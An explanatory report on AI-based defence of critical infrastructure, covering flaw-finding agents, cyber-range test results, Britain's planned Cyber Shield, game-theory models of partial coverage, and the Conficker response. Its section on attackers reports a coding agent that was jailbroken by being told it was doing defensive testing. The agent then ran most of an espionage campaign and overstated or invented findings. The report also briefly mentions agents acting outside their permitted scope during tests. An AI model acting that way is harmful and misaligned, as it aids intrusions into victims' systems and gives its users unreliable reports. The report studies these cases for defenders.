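# AI-run infrastructure security: why it needs international cooperation and what happens when coverage is partial

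## What AI-run infrastructure security is and what coverage means

AI-run infrastructure security is the use of artificial intelligence to protect the computers behind power grids, water systems, hospitals, banks and communications networks. Some of these computers handle office work like email and billing. Others, called operational technology, control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Today most operators, the organisations that run these computers, defend themselves by buying security products, paying someone to watch the alerts, and installing fixes when their suppliers publish them.

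A shared automated defence is a security system, run largely by AI, that several organisations or countries operate or rely on together. No worldwide defence of this kind exists. Individual companies and governments have scattered AI tools, and there are some national pilots and plans.

### The four jobs

AI-run infrastructure security has to find software flaws before attackers do, repair them, detect the intruders who get in anyway, and contain them before they do damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to divide this work into broader categories. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* groups finding and repairing flaws under "system hardening". The two are better kept separate, because AI has progressed much further in finding flaws than in repairing them.

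Google's Big Sleep is the best-known case. Google DeepMind built this agent with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In late 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a small database program built into phones, browsers and many other products, and the maintainers fixed the error before it reached a released version. In July 2025 Google announced that its threat analysts had seen signs that somebody was preparing to exploit an unknown SQLite flaw. Google said that Big Sleep located the flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2025-6965, and that the maintainers fixed it before the attack came. Outsiders cannot check what the attackers would have done. Big Sleep found and reproduced its flaws unaided, but Google had a person review the reports before sending them out.

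Governments now do similar work on their own systems. The UK case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the Government Cyber Coordination Centre as a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry. The Centre ran hackathons in which staff used frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to look for flaws in public-sector IT. They found over 400, all since patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, covers the same October announcement and reports that two pilots helped identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. The two counts may overlap.

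Repair takes longer because someone has to write a patch, check that it closes the hole without breaking anything else, and install it on every affected machine. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well AI systems could do the first two steps. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help on open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

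Those are good numbers for code in a repository, but a water utility that cannot stop a pump to restart its controller doesn't benefit until the patch is installed on the controller. The time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine is called the patch gap. So far, the clearest improvements in repair times have come from organisation. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. That is a large gain, but it isn't evidence that AI can take over installing patches.

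Detection software compares activity on a network with what is normal there, or with traces of known attacks, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Security products have used narrow AI techniques for years, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity*. Language models can also read through logs and alerts and flag the ones that deserve an analyst's attention, though a person usually decides what to do about them.

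In an autonomous response, a system contains an intruder without waiting for a person's approval, for example by disabling a stolen account, blocking an address or cutting a machine off from the network. Narrow versions are routine on office computers. Antivirus software quarantines files by itself, and Microsoft's Defender can disable an account or isolate a laptop once its confidence in an attack is high enough. Giving an agent wider discretion is much harder to justify, because agents have already acted outside their permitted scope during tests and because defenders such as a hospital's security team, unlike attackers, have to avoid breaking things. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC attributes the difficulty more to organisational politics than to technology.

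The NCSC has therefore published a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, in which the safest actions mostly involve advising a human. Chismon wants research that would make more actions provably safe. For example, if AI could analyse traffic logs and prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, the organisation could close the other routes automatically without risking cutting anyone off.

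### What the same models do for attackers

In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then targeted roughly thirty organisations, scouting networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, harvesting credentials, moving from machine to machine and sorting the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, add that the campaign fitted months of skilled work into a few days.

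Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is an estimate by the company whose product the attackers used.

Controlled tests give a cleaner measure of how fast this is moving. AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break through on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company that would take a human expert about twenty hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. By July, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to a joint British and American assessment cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. In the same assessment, Kimi K3, an open-weight model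 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. That is well behind the American models, but anyone can run an open-weight model from its published file, and no one can later switch it off.

AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range has separate Windows directory systems for the company's corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and no deliberately planted way in. The models had no login credentials and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator account. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports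 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Three features of the test limit what the result shows. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could get in from outside. The third limitation matters most for designing a defence: the range had automated endpoint protection but no security team or AI responder, so it tested hardening with very little detection and containment to back it up. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief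 technology officer, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team".

Attacks outside the laboratory are cruder. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine penetration-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They took down some services and breached some systems, but none of the flaws they exploited was new. This fits Woodward and Rogoyski's judgement, made before Zero Energy, that AI scales up the exploitation of existing gaps but does not yet create access where an operator's basic security is sound. Zero Energy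 is a reason to doubt how long sound basic security will be enough to keep AI-assisted attackers out.

Attempting an attack has already become cheaper. Being small used to give a utility some protection, because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts cost $168,000. An attacker who can get a capable model without its safeguards has much less reason to skip any operator, so it now matters more which operators a defence leaves out.

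### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant machines, operators, sectors or countries in which a defence is actually working. "Actually" excludes the licence that a hospital bought and never switched on. Coverage has five dimensions:

- **Machines:** how many of an operator's computers the defence runs on, counting operational technology and old equipment as well as laptops.
- **Operators:** how many of the organisations in a sector take part.
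- **Sectors:** whether the defence extends beyond, say, banking to the power and telecoms that banks depend on.
- **Countries:** how many states have operators inside it.
- **Time:** how much of the time the protection is in force, given patch gaps, unwatched nights and lapsed contracts.

Suppose a country enrols all 40 of its water utilities in a shared service that detects intrusions and delivers repairs. Coverage by operator is 100 per cent. The service runs on 6,000 of the utilities' 10,000 computers, so coverage by machine is 60 per cent. All 6,000 are in offices, and coverage of the machines that control the pumps is zero because their suppliers forbid extra software. Coverage also depends on how quickly repairs arrive. If a serious new flaw appears on the covered machines every 100 days and the repair takes eight days to arrive, those machines are protected 92 per cent of the time,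 and the service covers about 55 per cent of all machine-days (0.6 × 0.92). If the repair takes 50 days, the figure drops to 30 per cent. In either case, a minister could truthfully announce that every water utility has joined, because coverage by operator is still 100 per cent.

AI-run security tends not to cover old equipment. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in legacy technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. The agency handled 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem between January and May 2026.

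### Why infrastructure crosses borders and sectors

An operator's own coverage figure leaves out everything the operator depends on, and much of that lies in other sectors and other countries.

Software is the most obvious dependency. The SQLite flaw was in every product that contained the affected versions, wherever the product ran. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, which hospitals in both Lagos and Lyon use.

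Cloud providers concentrate the risk further. AISI says that most organisations now rely on cloud identity providers, managed services and cloud-based security tools, so a company abroad often checks their users' passwords. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority's website. That was an accident, but an intruder in the same place could have disrupted the same services.

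In March 2024, physical damage to four submarine cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted internet service and banking across much of West Africa. An attack on a supplier can also disrupt a sector that nobody was targeting. When attackers disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept running, but a defence covering every German energy company would have missed the attack because it took place in a satellite operator's network.

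### What is running and what is only planned

Each defence running today covers a single company or government. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for organisations that maintain critical software, crosses borders, but its members share a tool rather than a running defence.

Governments have so far agreed on advice. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), issued on 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) told leaders of organisations that frontier models would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urged organisations to disconnect what need not be online, patch faster (especially operational systems with long update cycles), replace unsupported equipment, tighten access, rehearse for incidents and use AI in their own defence.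 The advice is sensible, but it leaves each organisation to act separately. The statement sets up no common system and commits no government to running one.

The most developed plan for a shared automated defence is a national one, Britain's "Cyber Shield". The NCSC set out the blueprint in July 2026, as The Record reported in *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. "Red" agents would probe government networks and critical infrastructure for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them in real time. According to the requirements listed in Computer Weekly, the agents would be federated, so that each could work on national operations or under the authority of the organisation whose systems it protects, and they would communicate over secured channels and be able to share what they learn.

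Of the six functions in the blueprint, automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC acknowledges that some of the functions need significant progress in research, and it gives no timeline. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of its parent agency, GCHQ, has spoken of a capability operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In the United States, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes embedding AI in collective defence. Frontier models would identify vulnerabilities, and technical experts, often using the same models, would develop and deploy the patches.

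## Deciding which defences need every participant

Any shared automated defence will start without some operators, and most will never include them all. Some defences lose only a little effectiveness from these gaps, while others lose nearly all of it. A designer needs to know which kind they have before spending years recruiting the operators or states that stay outside.

Planners can test a proposed defence by naming the loss it should prevent, then imagining participants leaving one at a time and estimating how much more likely the loss becomes. If each departure adds a similar small amount of risk, the defence is a total-effort function, whose result depends on the sum of what all participants do, so 90 per cent coverage brings roughly 90 per cent of the benefit. If little changes until the most capable participant leaves, it is a best-shot function, whose result depends on the participant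 that does most. If losing a single operator brings back much of the danger, it is a weakest-link function, whose result depends on the participant that does least, and this is the kind that needs everyone. Defences against self-spreading malicious code instead have a coverage threshold, which can be well below 100 per cent.

Whether a defence needs every participant can depend on how the loss is defined. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of a file-sharing network. An attacker who wants to slow down a transfer must overcome the combined effort of all the machines that supply the file, so the defence is total-effort. An attacker who wants to remove the file altogether must defeat even the best-protected copy, so the defence is best-shot.

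It also matters whether a holdout's failure spreads to others. Grossklags and colleagues add a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker compromises whoever has the least protection and leaves the others alone. Such a holdout puts its own customers at serious risk, but the shared defence still works for its members. Anyone who argues that coverage must be universal should be able to say how an intruder would get from a holdout to a member.

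### Sum, minimum and maximum of effort

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian worked out who makes the effort in each case, using the defence of a city as his example. The strength of the city's wall may depend on the builders' total labour or on the wall's height at its lowest point. Or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

In his model a participant gains a value v if the system holds, and pays c for each unit of effort x. F is the combined effort, meaning the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's x. P(F) is the probability that the system holds, which rises with F but by less and less. Each participant's expected payoff is

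P(F)v − cx

and each keeps adding effort for as long as another unit brings in more than it costs. The ratio v/c therefore measures how motivated a participant is.

Suppose a bank and a water utility share a system, and P(F) = 1 − exp(−F), so each unit of effort removes about 63 per cent of the remaining chance of failure. A participant working alone then stops adding effort when reliability reaches 1 − c/v. If c = 5 for both, the bank, with v = 100, stops at 95 per cent, and the utility, with v = 20, stops at 75 per cent.

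Whether reliability depends on the sum of their efforts or only on the larger one, the bank works until reliability reaches 95 per cent and the utility does nothing. Varian's general result is that the participant with the highest v/c does all the work and the others free-ride. The 95 per cent is slightly below the 95.8 per cent that would be best for the two together, so the utility's lack of interest does little damage.

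If only the smaller effort counts, the bank gains nothing by doing more than the utility, so both stop at 75 per cent. The best level for the two together would be 91.7 per cent. This is lower than 95.8 per cent because both now have to pay for every improvement, but still far above the level they reach when each decides alone.

In a weakest-link function, a subsidy should therefore go to the least motivated party. Halving the bank's costs changes nothing, because the utility still stops at 75 per cent. Halving the utility's costs raises reliability to 87.5 per cent. Covering two-thirds of them raises it to 91.7 per cent, and in this example the bank would gain overall even if it paid the whole subsidy itself. In a total-effort or best-shot function, the subsidy should go to the most motivated party, here the bank, because that would improve protection for both, while halving the utility's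 costs would change nothing.

Participants in a weakest-link function can also get stuck at low effort. If both are doing very little, neither gains by doing more alone, so they may stay well below 75 per cent. Varian finds that this problem disappears if participants act in turn and each can see what the one before has done, which is a good reason to let members of a shared defence see each other's security levels. He also finds that strict liability, under which an operator pays for any failure it causes, doesn't in general produce the right effort in a weakest-link function. Courts need a standard of due care, with liability for operators who fall short of it.

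Varian shows that when defenders' costs differ, total-effort systems become more reliable as they grow, while weakest-link systems become less reliable. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both a defender with unusually low costs and one with unusually high costs.

### One way in among a thousand operators

Suppose that 1,000 operators connect to a shared system, and that an intruder who breaches any one of them can get into that system. Perfect protection covers 990 of the operators, and the other ten each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that all ten get through the year without a breach is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 65 per cent, even though 99 per cent of operators are covered.

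The chance of at least one breach would be 99.997 per cent with 100 holdouts, 88 per cent with 20, 41 per cent with five and 10 per cent with one. Recruiting the first 900 operators therefore barely reduces this particular risk, and nearly all of the benefit comes from recruiting the last few.

With no coverage, an average of 100 operators would suffer a breach each year. With 99 per cent coverage, the average would be one. If a breach hurt only the operator that suffered it, this coverage would remove 99 per cent of the harm. The holdouts are dangerous because a breach at one of them can expose the system that all the operators share.

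Full coverage doesn't make a design secure if one breach can expose the whole system, because even participants are unlikely to be perfectly protected. If all 1,000 operators joined and each still had a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 63 per cent, about the same as with ten badly protected holdouts.

The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent. If the ten holdouts all run the same faulty product, either all of them or none of them may be breached, and the chance of at least one breach falls towards 10 per cent. An attacker who can tell which operators lack protection raises that chance again by concentrating on those ten.

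### Stopping something that spreads

A worm is malicious code that copies itself from machine to machine. The Code Red worms of 2001 infected hundreds of thousands of internet hosts very quickly, as Moore, Shannon and colleagues recount in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). A defence can stop a worm without protecting every machine, because the outbreak dies out once each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other.

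Let R be the number of new infections that each infection causes when no machine has protection. Let v now stand for coverage and e for the effectiveness of the protection, meaning the share of attempted infections that it stops. If every machine is equally likely to come into contact with every other, a share ev of all attempts will fail. Each infection then causes R(1 − ev) new ones. That number is below one when v is greater than

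(1 − 1/R)/e

Epidemiologists use the same formula to set vaccination targets, as in *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission*.

With R = 5 and e = 0.9, the threshold is 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent. With e = 0.75 it comes to 107 per cent, so no coverage suffices. The same is true whenever e is below 1 − 1/R. Measles comes close to this limit. With a vaccine that is 95 per cent effective, the required coverage runs from about 88 per cent when R is 6 to nearly 100 per cent when R is 19, according to *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* *Sufficient to Achieve Measles Elimination from Europe?*

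Improving protection can therefore help more than adding members. In the example with R = 5, a fall in effectiveness from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the threshold from 89 to 100 per cent. An attacker who finds a way around a widely used product lowers its effectiveness on every machine that runs it, and recruiting more operators to the same product won't make up for that loss.

Coverage below the threshold still helps. At 70 per cent coverage with e = 0.9, each infection causes 1.85 others instead of five. In the tenth round of spreading, one initial infection leads to about 470 new ones, compared with nearly ten million with no protection (ignoring the limited number of machines). The worm keeps spreading, but defenders have far more time to respond.

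Random mixing is the assumption that every machine is equally likely to connect to every other. Real networks don't fit it, because machines mostly communicate with others in the same company, sector or country, and those often have the same gaps. *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* explains the effect among people: the more that unvaccinated people live near each other, the more likely an infected person's contacts are to be unvaccinated too.

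A country's average coverage can be above the threshold while a worm still spreads in one region. Suppose a country has ten regions of equal size, nine with complete coverage and one with none, and machines mostly contact others in the same region. Overall coverage is 90 per cent, just above the 89 per cent threshold. In the nine covered regions each infection causes 0.5 others, so the worm dies out there. In the uncovered region each infection causes five, so it keeps spreading.

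Choosing whom to cover can also lower the threshold. *Comparing the impact of vaccination strategies on the spread of COVID-19* simulated a vaccine that was 90 per cent effective against a disease with R = 2. The spread stopped at 48 per cent coverage when vaccination was targeted by household, 61 per cent when it was random, and 89 per cent when the oldest people were vaccinated first. The simple formula gives 56 per cent for the same disease and vaccine, so a planner should treat its answer as a first estimate. The computing equivalent of good targeting is to protect the best-connected points first.

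### When one operator's spending depends on another's

Reaching the required level of coverage depends on operators finding it worthwhile to join. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, ask when a firm will pay for protection if a partner's lapse can still hurt it. Their main example is airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. Pan Am could have inspected every bag its own passengers handed in and still lost the aircraft.

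Suppose each of two identical firms would suffer a loss L from a successful attack, and could suffer it only once. A firm that doesn't invest in security has a probability p of an attack that starts in its own systems. If a firm's partner doesn't invest, the firm also faces a probability q of an attack through that partner. Investing costs c and reduces a firm's p to zero, but doesn't change q.

If the partner has invested, the firm either pays c for protection or expects to lose pL without it, so it invests when c is below pL. If the partner hasn't invested, the firm's expected cost is c + qL with protection and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. The factor (1 − p) appears because the partner's failure adds no further loss if the firm's own failure has already caused it. The firm therefore invests only when c is below pL(1 − q). Protection is worth less when the partner hasn't invested, because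 the firm may pay for it and still suffer the loss.

With p = 0.1, L = 1,000 and q = 0.2, protection is worth 100 to a firm whose partner has invested and 80 to a firm whose partner hasn't. (Here q can be larger than p because an intruder may pass through the partner without harming it.) If protection costs 90, each firm invests if the other does and holds back if the other doesn't:

| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
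|---|---|---|
| **Firm invests** | Firm expects to pay 90 | Firm expects to pay 290 |
| **Firm does not invest** | Firm expects to pay 100 | Firm expects to pay 280 |

Both outcomes are stable. If both firms invest, each pays 90 and has no reason to stop. If neither invests, each expects to lose 280 but has no reason to start alone. Each firm needs confidence that the other will invest. A subsidy of just over 10 to one firm would get both to invest, as would a credible rule that binds them both.

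More partners make the problem much worse on computer networks, because malicious code can attack every connected network. In the airline version, the danger from other carriers stays roughly constant as their number grows, because a bomb can go off only once. With the same p, q and L, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks gives protection a value of 80 with one unprotected partner and about 11 with ten. The value approaches zero as the number of unprotected partners grows.

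The same dependence means that a small group's investment can lead everyone else to invest. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), which presents a more general version of the model, gives an example with three airlines. The third is the main source of danger to the other two. Protection costs each of those two 85 but is worth only 63 to them while nobody invests, so neither buys it. Once the third airline invests, protection is worth 90 to each of the others, and both buy it.

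The third airline won't invest first, because protection costs it 200 and is worth 162. A payment of just over 38 would close the gap. The first two airlines could easily afford it, because once all three invest, the expected cost falls from 433 to 85 for each of the first two and from 352 to 200 for the third. In a shared defence for utilities, the third airline's counterpart might be a maintenance contractor with remote access to dozens of utilities.

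The smallest group that can tip the rest is not always the cheapest to pay, although Heal and Kunreuther argue that it is. Suppose the costs in their example were 75 for each of the first two airlines and 199 for the third. Paying the third alone would still work and would cost 37. Paying the first two would cost 12 each, or 24 in total, and the third would then follow unpaid, because protection is worth 200 to it once the others are safe. A designer should start with the operators that endanger the most others, but still compare the cost of paying different groups.

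Tipping also requires that members stay exposed to outsiders. El Al also checked bags that arrived from other airlines, so a careless partner couldn't hurt it. When protection is that complete, every new participant lowers the risk for those who haven't joined, so they have less reason to join. Heal and Kunreuther put vaccination in this class. Adoption of a defence that shields its members completely from worms could therefore slow just as it nears the spread threshold.

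### Layers are not chains

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. He argues that engineers who design a secure system properly never build it as a chain. A burglar who breaks a lock still has to get past the alarm, and an intruder who gets through a company's firewall still faces network monitoring and antivirus software. Hoepman also describes electronic purses on smart cards. If a criminal clones a card, the same card number turns up in two distant places at about the same time. The scheme's operator can then blacklist the number so that every card reader refuses it, which keeps the loss small even though the card's own protection has failed.

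Adding a layer of defence greatly reduces the risk in the example of the thousand operators. Suppose the shared system inspects whatever arrives from its members and stops 95 per cent of intruders who have breached one of them. An intruder then has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting in through each of the ten holdouts, and the chance that at least one intruder succeeds drops from 65 per cent to about 5 per cent. Without the added layer, achieving the same reduction would require recruiting all ten holdouts, since even one leaves the risk at 10 per cent.

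Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, treat the two designs as opposite extremes. A weakest-link network falls if the attacker wins any one target, and a best-shot network survives if the defender holds any one. Real infrastructure can combine them. In their model, the attacker picks at most one network and, if it is a weakest-link network, strikes a single target in it. To bring down a best-shot network, the attacker must attack every target. Layering defences at each entrance to a shared system makes that entrance a small best-shot network, but the whole system still fails if any entrance does.

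The 5 per cent figure depends on the layers failing independently. If any trick that beats the first layer also beats the second, the chance stays at 65 per cent. Grossklags and colleagues note that a lack of diversity in software lets attackers repeat an attack easily, and two AI defences built on the same model could well have the same weaknesses. So Hoepman is right about well-designed systems, but the layers of a particular shared defence have to be tested together to find out whether it is one of them.

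Even where weak links exist, fixing all of them in advance may be a mistake. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, 2009) models a repeated contest in which the attacker uses the easiest remaining way in each round. The defender knows the possible ways in but is unsure which are easiest, and can either protect them beforehand or wait for an attack and repair what it exposes. Waiting can be rational if the defender is uncertain enough and late repairs don't cost too much extra.

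For example, an operator might have 20 possible entry points that each cost $10,000 a year to protect. Only three are easy enough to be worth an attacker's time, but the operator doesn't know which. Protecting all 20 costs $200,000 a year. If each attack costs the operator $30,000, it is much cheaper to wait and protect each entry point only after it is attacked. The operator loses $90,000 to the three attacks, then spends $30,000 a year protecting those entry points.

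Waiting stops making sense when a single attack can do severe damage. If each attack cost $5 million because it shut down a regional grid, the operator should protect all 20 entry points immediately. The case for waiting is also weaker if AI makes attacks so cheap that all 20 entry points become worth attacking, because the operator then loses $600,000 and ends up buying every protection anyway. AI that finds flaws for defenders weakens the case too, because the operator can find weak entry points without being attacked. Waiting is easier to justify for an operator that bears its own losses than for one whose breach opens a system that others share.

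### Sorting the five functions

A proposal for a shared automated defence usually combines several functions that don't all need the same coverage. Flaw-finding is the clearest best-shot case, since one capable team can find a flaw in software that everybody uses. Takedown, which means removing the servers or web addresses that attackers use to control their malicious code, is often weakest-link. The Conficker worm, for instance, could receive commands from any address on a long list that changed daily, so defenders had to block them all.

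Warnings are harder to classify. One alert member may be enough to spot a new attack, but a warning helps only the operators it reaches. If the warning also has to stay secret from the attacker, one careless recipient can spoil it for everyone by leaking it, so adding members makes warnings less reliable.

| Function | Usual type | If a tenth of operators stay out | What would change the type |
|---|---|---|---|
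| Flaw-finding | Best-shot | Little changes as long as the most capable finders take part | Total-effort for custom software that each owner has to examine separately |
| Patching | Total-effort | The missing tenth stays exposed and the rest keep their protection | A spread threshold if a worm can use the flaw; weakest-link if one unpatched machine opens a shared system |
| Warning | Best-shot for the first sighting, total-effort for delivery | Somebody probably still sees the attack, but the missing tenth may not hear of it | Weakest-link if the warning has to stay secret |
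| Blocking | Total-effort when each network filters its own traffic | Roughly a tenth of the hostile traffic still gets out | Weakest-link if attackers can send everything through any network that doesn't block |
| Takedown | Weakest-link when attackers can move elsewhere | Attackers move to providers in the missing tenth | Best-shot if the attackers depend on one server that a single authority can seize |

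## How internet-wide defences have failed with some participants missing

The fight against Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from November 2008, is the closest historical test of a takedown that needed almost everyone to take part. Stopping it came to depend on internet authorities in more than a hundred countries, and the great majority joined the effort. The worm's author nevertheless upgraded nearly a million machines, and six years later nearly a million were still infected.

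Networks have also spent many years adopting checks on false routes and forged sender addresses. Coverage is still partial, largely because the network that pays for a check is often not the one that the check protects.

### 250 names a day

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm began to exploit four weeks later. In January 2009, 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to an estimate cited in *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's review for the US Department of Homeland Security, which was based on interviews with 15 of the defenders. Infected computers waited for instructions, which the defenders planned to block.

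Until then, people who controlled botnets (networks of hijacked computers) usually sent orders through a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker's author gave every infected machine a formula that generated 250 new names a day. Each machine tried the day's names, so the author only had to register one of them and put new code there. Researchers soon worked out the formula and could list the names for any future day, but they had to block all 250 every day.

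Defenders who held a domain name could count infections by pointing the name at a sinkhole, a server that records every machine that contacts it. They still couldn't control the infected machines, which accepted only code signed with the malware author's cryptographic key.

Each name ended in a top-level domain such as .com or .org, and a registry manages each top-level domain. Version A of the worm used five top-level domains, and version B, released on 29 December, used eight. At first the security company Support Intelligence registered the names with its own money (Piscitello, *Conficker Summary and Review*, 2010). The same approach had failed a few months earlier against Srizbi, a spam botnet. The security firm FireEye held Srizbi's names for about two weeks, but then it ran short of funding and the botnet's owners regained control.

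On 3 February 2009, registries, Microsoft, security researchers and the FBI met in Atlanta with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. The registries volunteered to do the blocking themselves, and ICANN waived its fees. Three companies managed all five top-level domains that version A used, which made agreement much easier. The defenders had worried about China's .cn, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly. The coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February. By then it held every name that the worm would generate over the following ten days.

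### Two missed names

In March 2009 the group failed to block two domain names. The Rendon Group dates the lapses to 10 and 17 March and attributes them mainly to human error, including mistakes in generating the lists, though a later passage in its account counts three names. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) also reports errors on two occasions. Infected machines that contacted the unblocked names downloaded version C, a major rewrite of the worm. Including those that had already upgraded on 5 March, nearly a million machines received it.

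The group had to block 250 names a day, or about 12,000 between its announcement and the end of March. It missed two, a success rate of 99.98 per cent. Every registry it needed was taking part, so the failures came from members, as the weakest-link model predicts for a large group in which everyone is slightly fallible. Most members were volunteers, many with other full-time jobs, and they struggled to find time to double-check the lists. A few later said that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the errors.

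### One registry out of 110

From 1 April, version C would generate 50,000 names a day across about 110 top-level domains (116 by some counts), most of which belonged to individual countries. Each machine would try 500 of them. The group had less than three weeks to enlist more than 100 countries.

Suppose that the names had an even spread across the 110 domains and that one registry refused to help. About 455 names would then stay open (50,000 ÷ 110). If the author registers n of them, and each machine picks its 500 names at random, the chance that a given machine finds the author within a day is about

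1 − (1 − n/50,000)^500

| Names the author registers | Share of all names that defenders hold | Machines the author reaches in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 1% |
| 69 | 99.86% | 50% |
| 230 | 99.54% | 90% |
| 455 (one whole registry) | 99.09% | 99% |

At an assumed $10 a name, the author would pay $690 to reach half the botnet and $4,550 to reach nearly all of it.

Version C did reduce the damage from a single missed name. Machines with version B tried all 250 names, so one missed name could in principle reach every machine online that day. With version C, it could reach only about 1 per cent. However, a registry that did not cooperate still exposed almost the whole botnet to the attackers. The defenders knew the list in advance, so they would probably have noticed hundreds of suspicious registrations in one country, but they would have needed help from that country's registry to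 act on them.

ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response across all the country registries, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries wanted court orders, and Piscitello points out that even a one-day wait for one can hold up the response when the list changes daily. A few said that registering the names the way the group asked would break their national rules, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority of registries still cooperated.

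The Rendon Group reports that defenders blocked every domain name the worm could use on 1 April. This is hard to reconcile with its report that some registries said their rules forbade blocking. The day was also a weak test of the defence, because the worm made no serious attempt to update itself. People interviewed for the report thought a determined worm author would have found a gap.

The work took up registries' staff time. They had to check every generated name that already had an owner, because some of the owners were legitimate. One name on the worm's list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to a sinkhole before millions of infected machines could overload the airline's website. The work protected people around the world, who paid nothing for it. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, and some later said they would stop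 blocking version C's names.

### Updates that needed no web name

Machines infected with version C could also find one another by scanning the internet and pass files directly. In one method Piscitello describes, an infected machine that came under attack compared the incoming code with its own. If the two matched, it connected back to the attacking machine to share files. An update placed on a few machines could therefore spread to others without any of them looking up a domain name.

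Almost at once, around 8 April, the author used these direct connections to send version E to version C machines, where it installed spam software and a fake antivirus program. Asghari and colleagues report that the fake antivirus sold for $50 to $100 and that close to a million people bought it. Even if the registries had blocked all 50,000 names that day, they would not have prevented any of this.

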